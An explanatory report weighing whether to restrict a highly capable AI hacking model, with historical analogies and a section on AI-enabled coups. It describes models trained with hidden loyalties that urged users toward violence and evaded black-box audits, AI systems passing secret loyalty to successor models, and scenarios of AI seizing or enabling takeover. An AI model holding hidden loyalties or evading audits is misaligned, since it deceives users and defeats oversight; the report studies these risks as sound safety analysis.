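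The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reviewed the laboratory evidence in 2011. They found the genetic match consistent with the FBI's account but weaker than the government had claimed, and said the science alone could not establish where the spores came from. They didn't assess the rest of the FBI's case, such as Ivins's emails and the hours he kept. Even if the FBI had the wrong man, the spores probably came from a laboratory, because they belonged to a strain that laboratories had used for years. Whether an insider misused the material or somebody took it from a holder, a stock that the government kept for defence probably supplied the attack.

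### EternalBlue

An exploit is a program or technique that uses a flaw in software to do something the software's owner doesn't want, such as letting a stranger take control. EternalBlue exploited a flaw in the way Microsoft Windows shares files between computers. The US National Security Agency (NSA) kept it secret and used it to spy. Former officials told the *Washington Post* in 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years and gathered exceptional intelligence. They also said some staff had wondered whether the flaw was too dangerous to keep from Microsoft.

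A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the NSA's EternalBlue exploit on 14 April 2017. How the group obtained it is still not publicly known. Microsoft had released a fix a month earlier, reportedly after a warning from the NSA, but many organisations had not installed it. On 12 May a program called WannaCry used the exploit to spread between computers, locking their files and demanding payment. It hit more than 200,000 machines in about 150 countries, and British hospitals cancelled thousands of appointments. Estimates of the damage range from hundreds of millions of dollars to several billion. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

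NotPetya followed in June. It entered companies through an update to Ukrainian accounting software and spread around the world. The White House later put the damage at about $10 billion. The same governments blamed the Russian military.

The NSA bears only part of the responsibility for this harm. The people who released the programs are also responsible, and NotPetya stole passwords, which let it spread even to patched computers. The harm from secrecy is the damage that would have been avoided if the agency had told Microsoft about the flaw years earlier. More computers would then have been patched by 2017, though nobody can say how many, but the agency would have lost the intelligence it gathered by using the flaw.

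The US government has a procedure for making this choice, called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. It existed in some form before the leak, and the White House published its current rules in November 2017:

1. An agency that learns of a zero-day flaw reports it to a secretariat, which the NSA runs.
2. The secretariat informs the other agencies on a review board. They include the CIA and the Defense Department, but also the departments for commerce, homeland security and foreign affairs. Each has five working days to declare an interest.
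3. The agencies compare the danger of leaving the flaw open with the value of exploiting it. They consider how widely people use the software, how likely someone else is to find the flaw, and how much damage an attacker could do.
4. The board tries to agree and votes if it can't. An agency that objects can take the dispute to more senior officials.
5. If the decision is to disclose, the government normally tells the maker within seven working days. If it is to keep the flaw secret, the board looks at it again each year.

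Agreements with foreign governments or companies can exempt some flaws from the process. Everyone on the board works for the executive branch, so different parts of the government have to argue with each other, but outsiders have no vote. The board does at least judge separately whether each flaw is too dangerous to hold, and its judgment can change over time.

Unlike publishing smallpox or a bomb design, disclosing an exploit can also make it useless. Once the software's maker fixes the flaw and people install the fix, the exploit stops working for everyone, including the government that disclosed it. Publishing an AI model's weights would not take the model's capabilities away from anyone who already had them, though each flaw that Mythos Preview helps to fix makes that model slightly less dangerous.

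### Nuclear weapons

The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, when no other country had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. No country has used one in war since. This fits the claim that exclusive access removes counterweights. But the United States kept its monopoly for four more years, through the Soviet blockade of West Berlin, without using the bomb again.

Theft helped to end the American nuclear monopoly. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the wartime bomb project, gave the design to Soviet intelligence, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was close to a copy. The secret went to a rival state that had the factories to use it, and that state became a counterweight to the United States. Most people who worry about leaks picture something more like the spread of EternalBlue, an exploit that was stolen from the US National Security Agency and then used by many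 different attackers.

The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Even if the chance of war had been 1% every year, there would have been about a 44% chance of reaching 2026 without one. Near-accidents give reason to doubt that the risk was tiny. In 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and released two hydrogen bombs. A government engineer later wrote that one simple switch had prevented a major catastrophe. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported American missiles that didn't exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. The 1983 danger existed only because two rivals were each ready to answer the other's attack, so a rival that deters misuse can also make an accident more likely.

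Nuclear states also use their weapons without firing them. Days after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, President Putin put his nuclear forces on alert and threatened countries that might interfere. Western governments sent Ukraine weapons but no troops to fight. How well such threats work is disputed. The political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann studied decades of international demands and found that nuclear states were no better than others at making opponents give way. They think nuclear weapons are good for defence but poor for blackmail.

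The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, openly recognises five states as holders of nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. The other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and let inspectors check their nuclear material. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and all members, including the five, promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

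The treaty has probably helped to keep the number of nuclear-armed states low. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that there could be 15 to 25 within about a decade. There are nine today, including India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the treaty, and North Korea, which announced its withdrawal. But many countries complain that the five nuclear states recognised by the treaty have not kept their commitment to pursue disarmament. Although the world's stock has fallen from around 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, all five are modernising their arsenals. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

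Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons accepted inspections straight away. The nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament, but the promise had no deadline and they were strong enough to ignore complaints. A proposal to let a few firms or governments hold dangerous AI now, and share its benefits or give it up later, could fail in the same way.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

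A country that wants a nuclear bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which is hard to make and which inspectors can weigh. Smallpox samples are kept in known freezers. A thief, by contrast, can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place. Stealing them is more like stealing EternalBlue, the NSA's software exploit, except that no single patch can make a stolen model useless. A government that ordered a developer to delete a model would also struggle to prove that no copy survived. Inspectors could get some help from counting specialised chips, since running a large model for many users takes a great many of them.

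Governments could restrict smallpox virus to two laboratories because almost nobody else had a use for it. Mythos 5, by contrast, shares its weights with Fable 5, which the public uses for ordinary work. Giving up the model would therefore deprive people of far more than destroying the virus would. Misuse would also be harder to spot, because a request to find flaws in a program looks much the same from a defender as from an attacker. Nuclear technology is a partial precedent, since reactors and bombs use related materials, but reactor fuel needs further processing before it can go into a bomb.

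Private firms hold the most capable AI models, whereas states own the nuclear weapons and ran the programmes behind Sverdlovsk and EternalBlue. This is partly reassuring, because courts and regulators can act against a company, as the US government did with its export controls on Anthropic, while nobody could order the Soviet army to open its plant. But a firm must win customers and satisfy investors, and the public can't vote out its managers. A government that was supposed to restrain the firm becomes a holder itself if it takes over the model or becomes its most privileged user.

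The largest difference is in what a holder can do at home. An AI model can do surveillance and office work without outsiders noticing, so a president could use one to read citizens' messages, pick out dissidents and replace officials who refuse an order. A nuclear missile can't do any of this, and firing one is impossible to hide, so rivals know when to retaliate. EternalBlue is again the nearest case, because the NSA used it for years without its targets knowing, but an exploit only gives access, and people still have to decide what to do with what they find. Eight decades without nuclear war therefore provide very little evidence about whether a government or company would turn exclusive AI against its own country.

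## What keeping a model from the public prevents, and for how long

The case for restricting a model like Mythos Preview depends largely on how many people would otherwise get it. Suppose one person in a million would use it to cause as much destruction as possible. A group of 10,000 employees at vetted organisations would have about a 1% chance of including at least one such person, while 100 million members of the public would include about 100. The rate is invented, and people with bad intentions would probably try harder than others to get the model. But a group has to be fairly small before it is likely to contain nobody dangerous.

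Once a model's weights are public, nobody can take the model back from people who misuse it. The UK's AI Security Institute calls this "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

After someone finds a software flaw, the maker has to write a fix and users have to install it. The fix can also show attackers where the flaw was, which endangers users who haven't installed it yet. The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* cites Anthropic's report that Mythos Preview turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working exploits within hours, for about $2,000 each. A hospital that takes two weeks to install an update would be exposed for nearly all of that time.

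### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers what might happen if a technology made mass destruction easy. He imagines that people could have made an atomic bomb with just a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. He thinks the secret would have got out whatever governments did, and that some people would have used it to destroy cities.

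Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, the police can't reliably stop individuals from committing terrible acts, and no authority can reliably solve the most serious problems between states. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of global output for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

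How easy an attack has to be to threaten civilisation depends on how much damage it does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. Bostrom expects that civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years if the same team could make a germ that killed billions after a single release.

He estimates that halving the number of people who want mass destruction would cut the risk from such a technology by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows whether a catastrophe would take one attacker or thousands, and halving the number helps only if the threshold lies between the old number and the new one. The same reasoning applies to halving the number of people with access, which suggests that a restriction would have to be much tighter to make a large difference. Going from 100 million users to 10,000, a cut by a factor of 10,000, would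 help across a much wider range of possible thresholds.

Bostrom thinks secrecy can at best delay the danger, because other people will make the same discovery. He still values the delay, since protective technologies may arrive in the meantime. For lasting protection he turns to policing through a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI analyses the recordings, and officers intervene when something looks suspicious. It would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output.

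Bostrom acknowledges that better surveillance could help despots protect themselves from rebellion, and that a world government dominated by a harmful ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He adds that even a system governments built in advance and kept on standby could make oppression more likely. He gives no verdict on whether the protection would be worth these risks. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that the world was becoming more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too heavily on governance.

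Supporters of restriction can use Bostrom's paper to argue that keeping a dangerous model inside a few companies interferes with ordinary people's liberty much less than watching everyone who might have downloaded it. But Bostrom also describes a vulnerability that restricting public access does not address, in which powerful states have strong incentives to use a destructive technology themselves.

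### What attackers would gain in hacking

The public already had good tools for finding software flaws before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reported in February that the publicly released Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source code during testing. The case for withholding Mythos Preview should therefore count only how much better it is than the tools the public already had.

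Some critics think that gain is small. Stanislav Fort, who founded the security company AISLE, gave other models code samples that Anthropic had published to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities. According to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, all eight models he tested spotted a serious flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, and one of them was small and very cheap. But Fort had given them the function that contained the flaw, whereas Anthropic said Mythos Preview had found and exploited it by itself. The models were also erratic. One that did well on the FreeBSD flaw wrongly declared flawed code from another system, OpenBSD, to be safe.

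Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) goes further, denying that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws and complaining that Anthropic won't release the details. It may be right about finding flaws, but attackers also have to turn a flaw into a working exploit, and there the difference looks much larger. In July, SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* reported that in tests by Semgrep, which makes code-checking tools, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 slightly outscored the Claude models tested at detecting one common type of flaw. But Semgrep's co-founder, Drew Dennison, said that no open-weight model was close to Mythos at producing working exploits.

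The AI Security Institute provided evidence independent of Anthropic and its competitors. It built a simulated corporate network and designed a 32-step attack on it, from initial exploration to full takeover, that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports the results from April 2026. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

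A checkpoint of Mythos Preview saved later in training completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. Each version had only ten attempts, so the difference between them could be due to chance. The simulated network had no active defenders or security software, and setting off alarms had no consequences for the model. The test therefore supports the claim that Mythos Preview could take over a small, badly protected network, which many small businesses probably have, but it doesn't establish that the model could break into a bank.

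Mythos Preview would most help outsiders who can already use public models to find software flaws but can't write the exploits. An intelligence agency with skilled hackers would mainly work faster with it.

### What novices would gain in biology

There is much less evidence about biological weapons, and the best of it is fairly reassuring about older models. In a randomised trial published in February 2026, researchers gave 153 novices laboratory tasks that resembled the steps for producing a virus. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, while the others had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, and the difference was not statistically significant.

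These percentages represent only four or five people in each group, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. It is still evidence against the idea that a 2025 chatbot could turn an ordinary person into a competent virologist. But models improved a great deal in the following year, and a trained biologist stuck on one step may get more out of a model than a beginner who struggles with every step. No trial shows whether a 2026 model's biological knowledge would help attackers, so trial evidence can't settle whether to withhold it.

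### How soon others catch up

Outsiders don't need a restricted model if somebody else publishes one that is just as good. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that open-weight models lag the best closed ones by about four months overall. The AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months in hacking ability, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

The institute got the lower figure from 70 separate tasks, on which GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Opus 4.6 from February. The higher figure comes from simulated network attacks, which the institute treats as weaker evidence because it had fewer of them. The Decoder reports that the institute did not tune the open models for the tests, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

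If the same lag held for Mythos Preview, counted from its announcement on 7 April, an open-weight equivalent would arrive between early August and early November 2026. The institute measured that lag on earlier models, however, and Mythos Preview improved so sharply at writing exploits that other models may take longer to match it. Anthropic forecast that rival developers would catch up 6 to 12 months from 2 June, between December 2026 and June 2027. The Stimson Center relies on an estimate of six to nine months from the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, which falls between the institute's lag and Anthropic's forecast.

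OpenAI, a rival developer, caught up faster. By July, its GPT-5.6 had beaten Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of how well models write exploits, SC Media reported. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI on that test lasted about three months. OpenAI also restricted its model's strongest cyber functions to approved users, so the public still had no access to either model's full abilities.

If open models catch up within a few months, restricting a model prevents misuse for only that long, which weakens the case for restriction. A short lag also weakens the case against letting firms and governments hold the model, because they have its abilities to themselves for only those months. But by the time open models reach the level of Mythos Preview, Anthropic and OpenAI will have stronger ones, so they will keep their lead even though their exclusive hold on each model's abilities is temporary.

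### Whether defenders use the time

A temporary restriction can do lasting good if defenders repair their systems before attackers get an equivalent model. Suppose the restriction lasts six months and defenders fix 10% of the remaining flaws each month. When it ends, 53% of the original flaws will still be open. If defenders fix only 2% a month, 89% will still be open, and the restriction will mostly have postponed the damage.

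Some defenders have used the head start to fix flaws in their software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Palo Alto Networks put out a release with over five times its usual number of patches. The partners had found 10,000 or more serious flaws, but Anthropic did not say how many they had repaired in total.

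Better figures exist for open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself. In mid-June, the Atlantic Council counted 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, who had patched 97 of them. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of 629 patches. The share of flaws with a known patch had doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one had tripled from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500.

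Not all of those are real flaws. Anthropic pays outside security firms to check its findings, and they judged 94% of those they reviewed to be valid. But the firms can't keep up, so Anthropic also sends many reports to maintainers unchecked. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, found that 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic described no vulnerability at all, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). He had confirmed six, all of low severity. Curl has been checked unusually thoroughly for years, so other projects may have more flaws left to find.

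VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, is harsher in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It found only 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, about a third of the total Anthropic reports on its dashboard, and just 15 of those fixes had appeared since early September. Attackers are known to have used only 2 of 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, which VulnCheck takes as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. That low count is weak evidence about what a release would do, because Anthropic told the software makers about these flaws before the public, and a criminal with the same model would tell nobody.

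Defenders are mostly short of people. Anthropic found that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked the company to report flaws more slowly. Companies that repair their own code can go much faster. In three weeks, Claude Security customers patched more than 2,100 flaws using Opus 4.7, a publicly available model. They did this without the restricted model, Mythos Preview, which suggests that many defenders need staff and time more urgently than access to it.

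Even these counts overstate how safe people are, because a patch protects only those who install it, as WannaCry's victims found out.

So far, the delay has helped the makers of major browsers and other large vendors more than it has helped volunteer projects. In April, Schneier and Lie warned that models like Mythos Preview work best on the kinds of software they saw most often in training, so they may miss flaws in medical devices, industrial controls and regional banking systems. An attacker who knows such a system well could make up for the model's weakness. Schneier and Lie wanted Anthropic to give access to more academic researchers and specialists, because the roughly 50 companies with access could not replace the expertise of everyone outside them.

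### Resilience instead of restriction

Others would focus mainly on resilience, society's ability to withstand misuse no matter who has the model. The Stimson Center argues that restriction works only in the very short term and takes attention and money away from repairing software. It proposes faster patching with more resources, and systems that detect intruders by their behaviour even when the flaw they used is unknown. It cites a White House proposal to cut $700 million from the 2027 budget of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, as a sign of neglect.

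It is less clear that restriction caused this neglect. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview and paid for security work at the same time, and a government could restrict models without cutting CISA's budget. Glasswing is an attempt to build resilience during restriction. The Stimson Center concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for the first model of this kind. It disagrees with Anthropic mainly over how long restriction should last and whether it becomes a habit.

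In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a model's developer is badly placed to prevent misuse, because harm depends on context that the model doesn't have. A request for a persuasive email could come from a salesperson or a fraudster. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put most defences closer to the target, for example by using filters that catch fraudulent emails wherever they come from. They also think that keeping AI from spreading would take increasingly strict controls as it gets cheaper to build. In their view, relying on a few tightly held models makes society more fragile, since one failure would affect many people.

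Their point about context is a good objection to filters like the one on Fable 5, which judge a request mainly by its content, but a weaker objection to vetting. When Anthropic checks that a customer maintains a power company's software, it learns something about the purpose of a request that it couldn't learn from the text alone. However, vetting also leaves Anthropic to decide who deserves access.

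October 2026 was a difficult test of resilience. Makers and researchers disclosed so many critical flaws, including one in the software-development platform GitLab, that people began to call the month "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, described it as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to appear in practice, and asked whether he had misjudged the danger from open models. He also thought that the heavy strain on the people who respond to attacks looked like "the system working". A rush of disclosures fits both interpretations, because it means that somebody is finding flaws before all of them cause disasters, but each announcement also starts a race between attackers and the people who have to install the fix.

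The case for resilience is weaker for engineered pandemics. A software company can send a finished patch to a billion devices within days at almost no cost. Regulators approved the first COVID-19 vaccines about 11 months after the virus's genome was published, which was exceptionally fast, and health workers then had to inject billions of people. Deaths in the meantime are permanent, whereas a damaged computer can often be restored from a backup. Defenders have improved most computer security by learning from early attacks, but they would have no chance to do so in Bostrom's example of a germ that kills billions after a single release.

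Better air filtration, disease monitoring and vaccine factories would help against both biological attacks and natural outbreaks, but they take years to build. If open models follow closed ones by four to seven months in biology, as they do in hacking, withholding a single model won't delay attackers nearly long enough. A restriction that lasted long enough would have to cover every developer in every country, or block attackers at some step other than access to a model.

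Bostrom suggests one such place. Governments could require laboratories to order DNA from a few closely monitored suppliers instead of buying their own machines to make it. The suppliers could refuse dangerous orders, whichever model had helped to design them. This would reduce the need to restrict AI, but it would restrict access to DNA-making machines instead, and somebody would have to supervise the suppliers.

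## How exclusive access could be used to seize power

Patches and vaccines protect people against criminals and terrorists who get hold of a dangerous model, but they do little against a company head or a president who already has one and wants to rule without anyone's consent.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, raised this danger in his January 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology". According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he discussed authoritarian governments and then wrote that "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves". These companies control large datacentres and know best how to use the most capable models. Some also have daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people, and Amodei thought they could try to brainwash these users.

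Amodei knows the subject well, and the scrutiny he asked for would apply to his own company, Anthropic, too. He may also gain from asking, since it makes Anthropic look more trustworthy than its rivals. There is no known case of an AI-enabled coup, meaning an illegitimate seizure of power by a small group that relies on AI in place of human supporters, and his warning isn't evidence that anyone is planning one.

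The most detailed account of how someone might use AI to stage a coup is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. It concerns AI that outperforms the best human experts at skills such as designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking. According to the paper, AI in April 2025 was still too limited to help much with a coup. Models have since become far better at hacking, as Mythos Preview showed, but no country has replaced its army with robots. The case therefore rests mostly on reasoning about future systems.

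### Why coups have needed many people

Military officers and other elites carried out more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, though very few in mature democracies. In a military coup, officers seize power suddenly, while in an executive coup, a leader already in office removes the checks on their power one at a time, for example by filling the courts with loyalists. In AXRP's *46*, a podcast interview about the report, Davidson gives Venezuela as an example of an executive coup. It had been a democracy for decades but was widely seen as authoritarian by 2020.

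Davidson uses Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how military coups work. Soldiers don't want to fight their own comrades, and most want to be on the winning side. A plotter therefore has to convince each unit that the others have already gone along, which is why plotters capture radio stations. Some plotters have called the top commanders to a meeting, announced that everyone present supports the coup, and waited to see whether anybody objected.

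A tenth of the army may be enough to seize power if the rest don't know how many of their comrades would resist. But a plotter still has to recruit that tenth, and in a country like the United States almost nobody would join, because soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect other soldiers to be too.

The new rulers also need people's cooperation after they seize power. In Ghana, the leaders of one military coup eventually handed power back because so much of society was unhappy with how they governed. An elected leader who wants to become a dictator likewise needs officials to carry out orders, and has to offer them an ideology or excuse they can accept. Sufficiently capable AI could do the work of the soldiers, officials and ordinary workers without being given an excuse.

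### AI that openly obeys one leader

A head of state could seek this kind of AI openly. Forethought imagines a country replacing soldiers with AI-controlled robots during a confrontation with a rival. The head of state argues that the robots should obey the commander-in-chief, as soldiers do. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state but never settle which comes first, so some of the robots would obey an illegal order.

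Davidson thinks a robot army that simply obeyed the president would violate the intention of the US Constitution. He isn't confident that it would violate the text, since the framers did not plan for robots.

For a leader to seize power with AI, it has to be able to do the jobs of soldiers or officials, the government has to deploy a lot of it, and it has to obey reliably. The leader doesn't need better AI than everyone else, or the whole army. Davidson points out that if 10% of the machines are loyal and the other 90% do nothing whenever it is unclear who is in charge, the 10% may win. A seemingly cautious rule that military robots do nothing in a constitutional crisis could therefore help whoever started the crisis.

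A president could also seize power more quietly, through the civil service. Governments have many legal powers that they rarely use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, a president could investigate every opponent for every minor offence. Human officials sometimes refuse such orders or tell a journalist. A president who replaced the staff of an electoral commission with obedient AI would remove people whose job is to refuse improper requests.

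A company head could demand obedience inside the company more easily than a general could in the military, where other commanders and the civilian government also have a say in how the AI works. Forethought describes managers who train AI systems that do engineering work to follow any legal instruction. The managers reject further ethical limits because these would hurt productivity. The systems would then help with unethical work that no law yet forbids, which might include tampering with the company's next model.

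A head of state would have to do much of this in public, so legislators, courts and voters could object before the machines were in place. Developers could train military AI to obey the law over any commander, and the army could divide control among many officers. But it is hard to decide in advance what a drone should do when the president and the supreme court disagree about what the law is, and many people wouldn't want a drone to make that judgment. A war would also leave less time for debate. The developer may have some say over military uses, though Anthropic and the Pentagon have already fallen out over this.

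### AI with a secret loyalty

A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, deliberately put into a model, to serve one person or group while appearing to work for its users. A senior employee or a foreign spy could try to create one, but Forethought is most worried about the heads of AI companies, because a company head, unlike a president, has no accepted reason to command the army and so can't demand its loyalty openly.

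At present, a company head who wanted to make an AI model secretly loyal to them would need help from engineers, any of whom might talk. If AI did most of the research, the head could order AI workers to make the next model secretly loyal, and that model could do the same to its successor. By the time an army bought a system descended from these models, there might be no human who knew about the loyalty.

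The loyalty would have to go undetected in every test that employees, customers and the army ran, and in later tests that nobody has invented yet. Davidson notes that if the company kept a copy of the weights, someone might discover the loyalty five years later. He also doubts that an army would put a general-purpose model directly in charge of its drones. Hundreds of specialised systems would probably control different equipment, and the secretly loyal model would have to design them so that its master could command them all. Military engineers already look for foreign sabotage, so they might notice. Davidson thinks it may turn out to be impossible to do this undetected.

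In an experiment on detection, Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained small open-weight models to favour a particular politician. When a user had extreme views that would benefit that politician if acted on, the models encouraged the user to act, even violently, in about 70% of test conversations. They almost never did so otherwise, including when a different politician stood to benefit.

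They then audited the models by talking to them, as an outside tester without access to the weights would. They varied how much the auditor knew:

| What the auditor knew | What scripted tests found |
|---|---|
| The model may have a hidden aim | Nothing |
| The aim may be loyalty to someone | Nothing |
| Also the circumstances that set it off | Nothing |
| The politician's name, but not the circumstances | The loyalty in 0% to 17% of attempts, depending on the model and the test |

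An automated auditor, an AI agent that stages whole conversations, did no better without the politician's name. When given both the name and the circumstances, it drew out the behaviour in 40% to 50% of its audits of the main models. But one ordinary model with no such training also gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its audits, so even the auditor's results were not clear proof.

Checking the training data worked better. A separate AI model read samples of the training conversations and picked out suspicious ones even when they made up only about 3% of the total, though it made more mistakes as they became rarer. An auditor who can see the data has a much better chance of finding a problem than one who can only talk to the model. But the company decides what the auditor sees, and a company head who is hiding something would have a strong reason to refuse access to the data.

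These models were small, and urging a user towards violence is far simpler than plotting a coup over several generations of AI. The experiment doesn't show that anyone could give a leading model a loyalty that every test would miss. It also left out methods that examine a model's internal workings. Lamerton and Roger cite an earlier study in which such methods could recover a hidden objective, while asking the model never worked under realistic conditions.

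### Abilities that nobody else has

People with exclusive access may also use powerful AI against a government that never installed it. Company heads get this access by default, since their companies have each model first. A head of state would have to take over an AI project or demand access on national-security grounds. A few military officers might have access because of their security clearance.

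Forethought expects access to become more concentrated. Rising costs could leave fewer developers, and AI could replace the researchers at each developer who now use the newest models. Safety rules may also keep the best hacking and weapons abilities even from most employees, though a chief executive might be able to get an exemption. A restriction meant to stop terrorists could then leave a handful of people with abilities that nobody else can match or examine.

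**Cyber offence** might let a small group take over an army's robots. This would be easier if one company's AI designed most of them, because they may share the same flaws. Hacking could also help with a traditional coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, plotters hack an AI system that advises the whole army and use it to tell everyone that the coup already has broad military support.

**Weapons development** could help a group seize power if AI could both design weapons and run the factories. Anyone who builds a private army today needs many workers over a long time, and one of them is likely to report it. A company with automated factories could make small drones in secret.

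**Strategy** means advice on alliances, elections and gaps in the law. Davidson expects AI to become good at this later than at programming. A developer can check within seconds whether a program runs, but a political plan may take years to succeed or fail.

Only a very large advantage would make such plans realistic. Forethought calculates that by 2030 a company might run between 1 and 10 billion AI workers, each working about five times as many hours as a person. That figure is highly uncertain because it assumes AI as efficient as the human brain. Even with that many workers, Davidson isn't sure that exclusive access alone would be enough. He thinks plotters would most likely use it to get AI loyal to them into the army. Others could prevent this if they had similar systems or knew what the plotters' systems could do. Forethought therefore wants developers to share dangerous abilities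 with several overseers, though not always with the public.

### How well AI persuades

The best evidence is for AI's ability to persuade. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 participants, who argued by text with either an AI model or a person. In the political experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

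The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours each, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did, and AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Another eight hours of coaching, with practice against the AI that had beaten them, made no statistically clear difference. No debater beat the AI average by more than chance would explain.

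The AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the AI had to write as briefly and slowly as a human, it only tied with the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, whether or not the claims were accurate, and participants mostly could not tell when a claim was false.

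AI also raised more money than professional fundraisers. People gave Save the Children 21.3 pence more of a £1 bonus after talking to AI than after an unrelated chat, and 6.6 pence more after talking to a professional fundraiser.

When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, neither effect was detectable after about four and a half months. A would-be ruler would therefore have to keep reaching people, which is easier for a company whose chatbot they use every day. The participants were also paid to take part, and persuading someone to support a policy is much easier than persuading a soldier to break an oath.

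The study doesn't measure what exclusive access adds, because it used models that anyone could pay for. If two candidates can both hire the same AI, neither has an advantage. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the supplier may still have an advantage, since it can decide which positions its models will argue for. Equal access to a hosted service wouldn't solve this, but open weights would help more, because users can retrain a model to argue the other side.

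### One scenario from start to finish

In one of Forethought's scenarios, the three dangers occur together. In 2030 the US government brings all leading AI development into one project and gives its director very broad authority. Once the project has an AI that can improve itself, the director gradually replaces the human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him.

In one scenario, the head of an AI project starts to fear that military officials will misuse what he is building. His AI adviser, which nobody else can consult, suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him. He agrees, and each generation passes the loyalty on to the next. Outside organisations test the systems thoroughly but find nothing, because the project's technology is far ahead of theirs. The army then installs the systems in its drones, tanks and communications.

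When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, the director orders combat robots to surround the White House. The generals can't override the robots. The director declares himself head of state and promises more rational government.

The director starts with a reasonable worry about the army and a tool that could address it, which is more believable than a villain who plans from the beginning to rule the country. Checking people's motives when they are appointed wouldn't be enough, because someone like him has no intention of seizing power at that point.

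The plan could still fail at many points. The human researchers might raise the alarm as they lose their jobs. Auditors with access to the training data might find what outside testers missed. The army could have bought some of its robots from another supplier, but in this scenario the government has removed that option by merging the projects. A story with so many steps is unlikely to happen exactly as written. But the steps make one another more likely, because a director with better AI than anyone else can hide a loyalty more easily and get better advice on what to do next.

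### What could prevent a coup

Rival developers are an obstacle to seizing power, especially for a company head. Davidson knows of no weapons manufacturer that has used its own products to stage a coup. He says this is because the weapons need soldiers to operate them and because armies buy from several companies, which would have to conspire. OpenAI overtook Mythos Preview at writing exploits in about three months, so no company seems to have a lead that would let it defeat an army.

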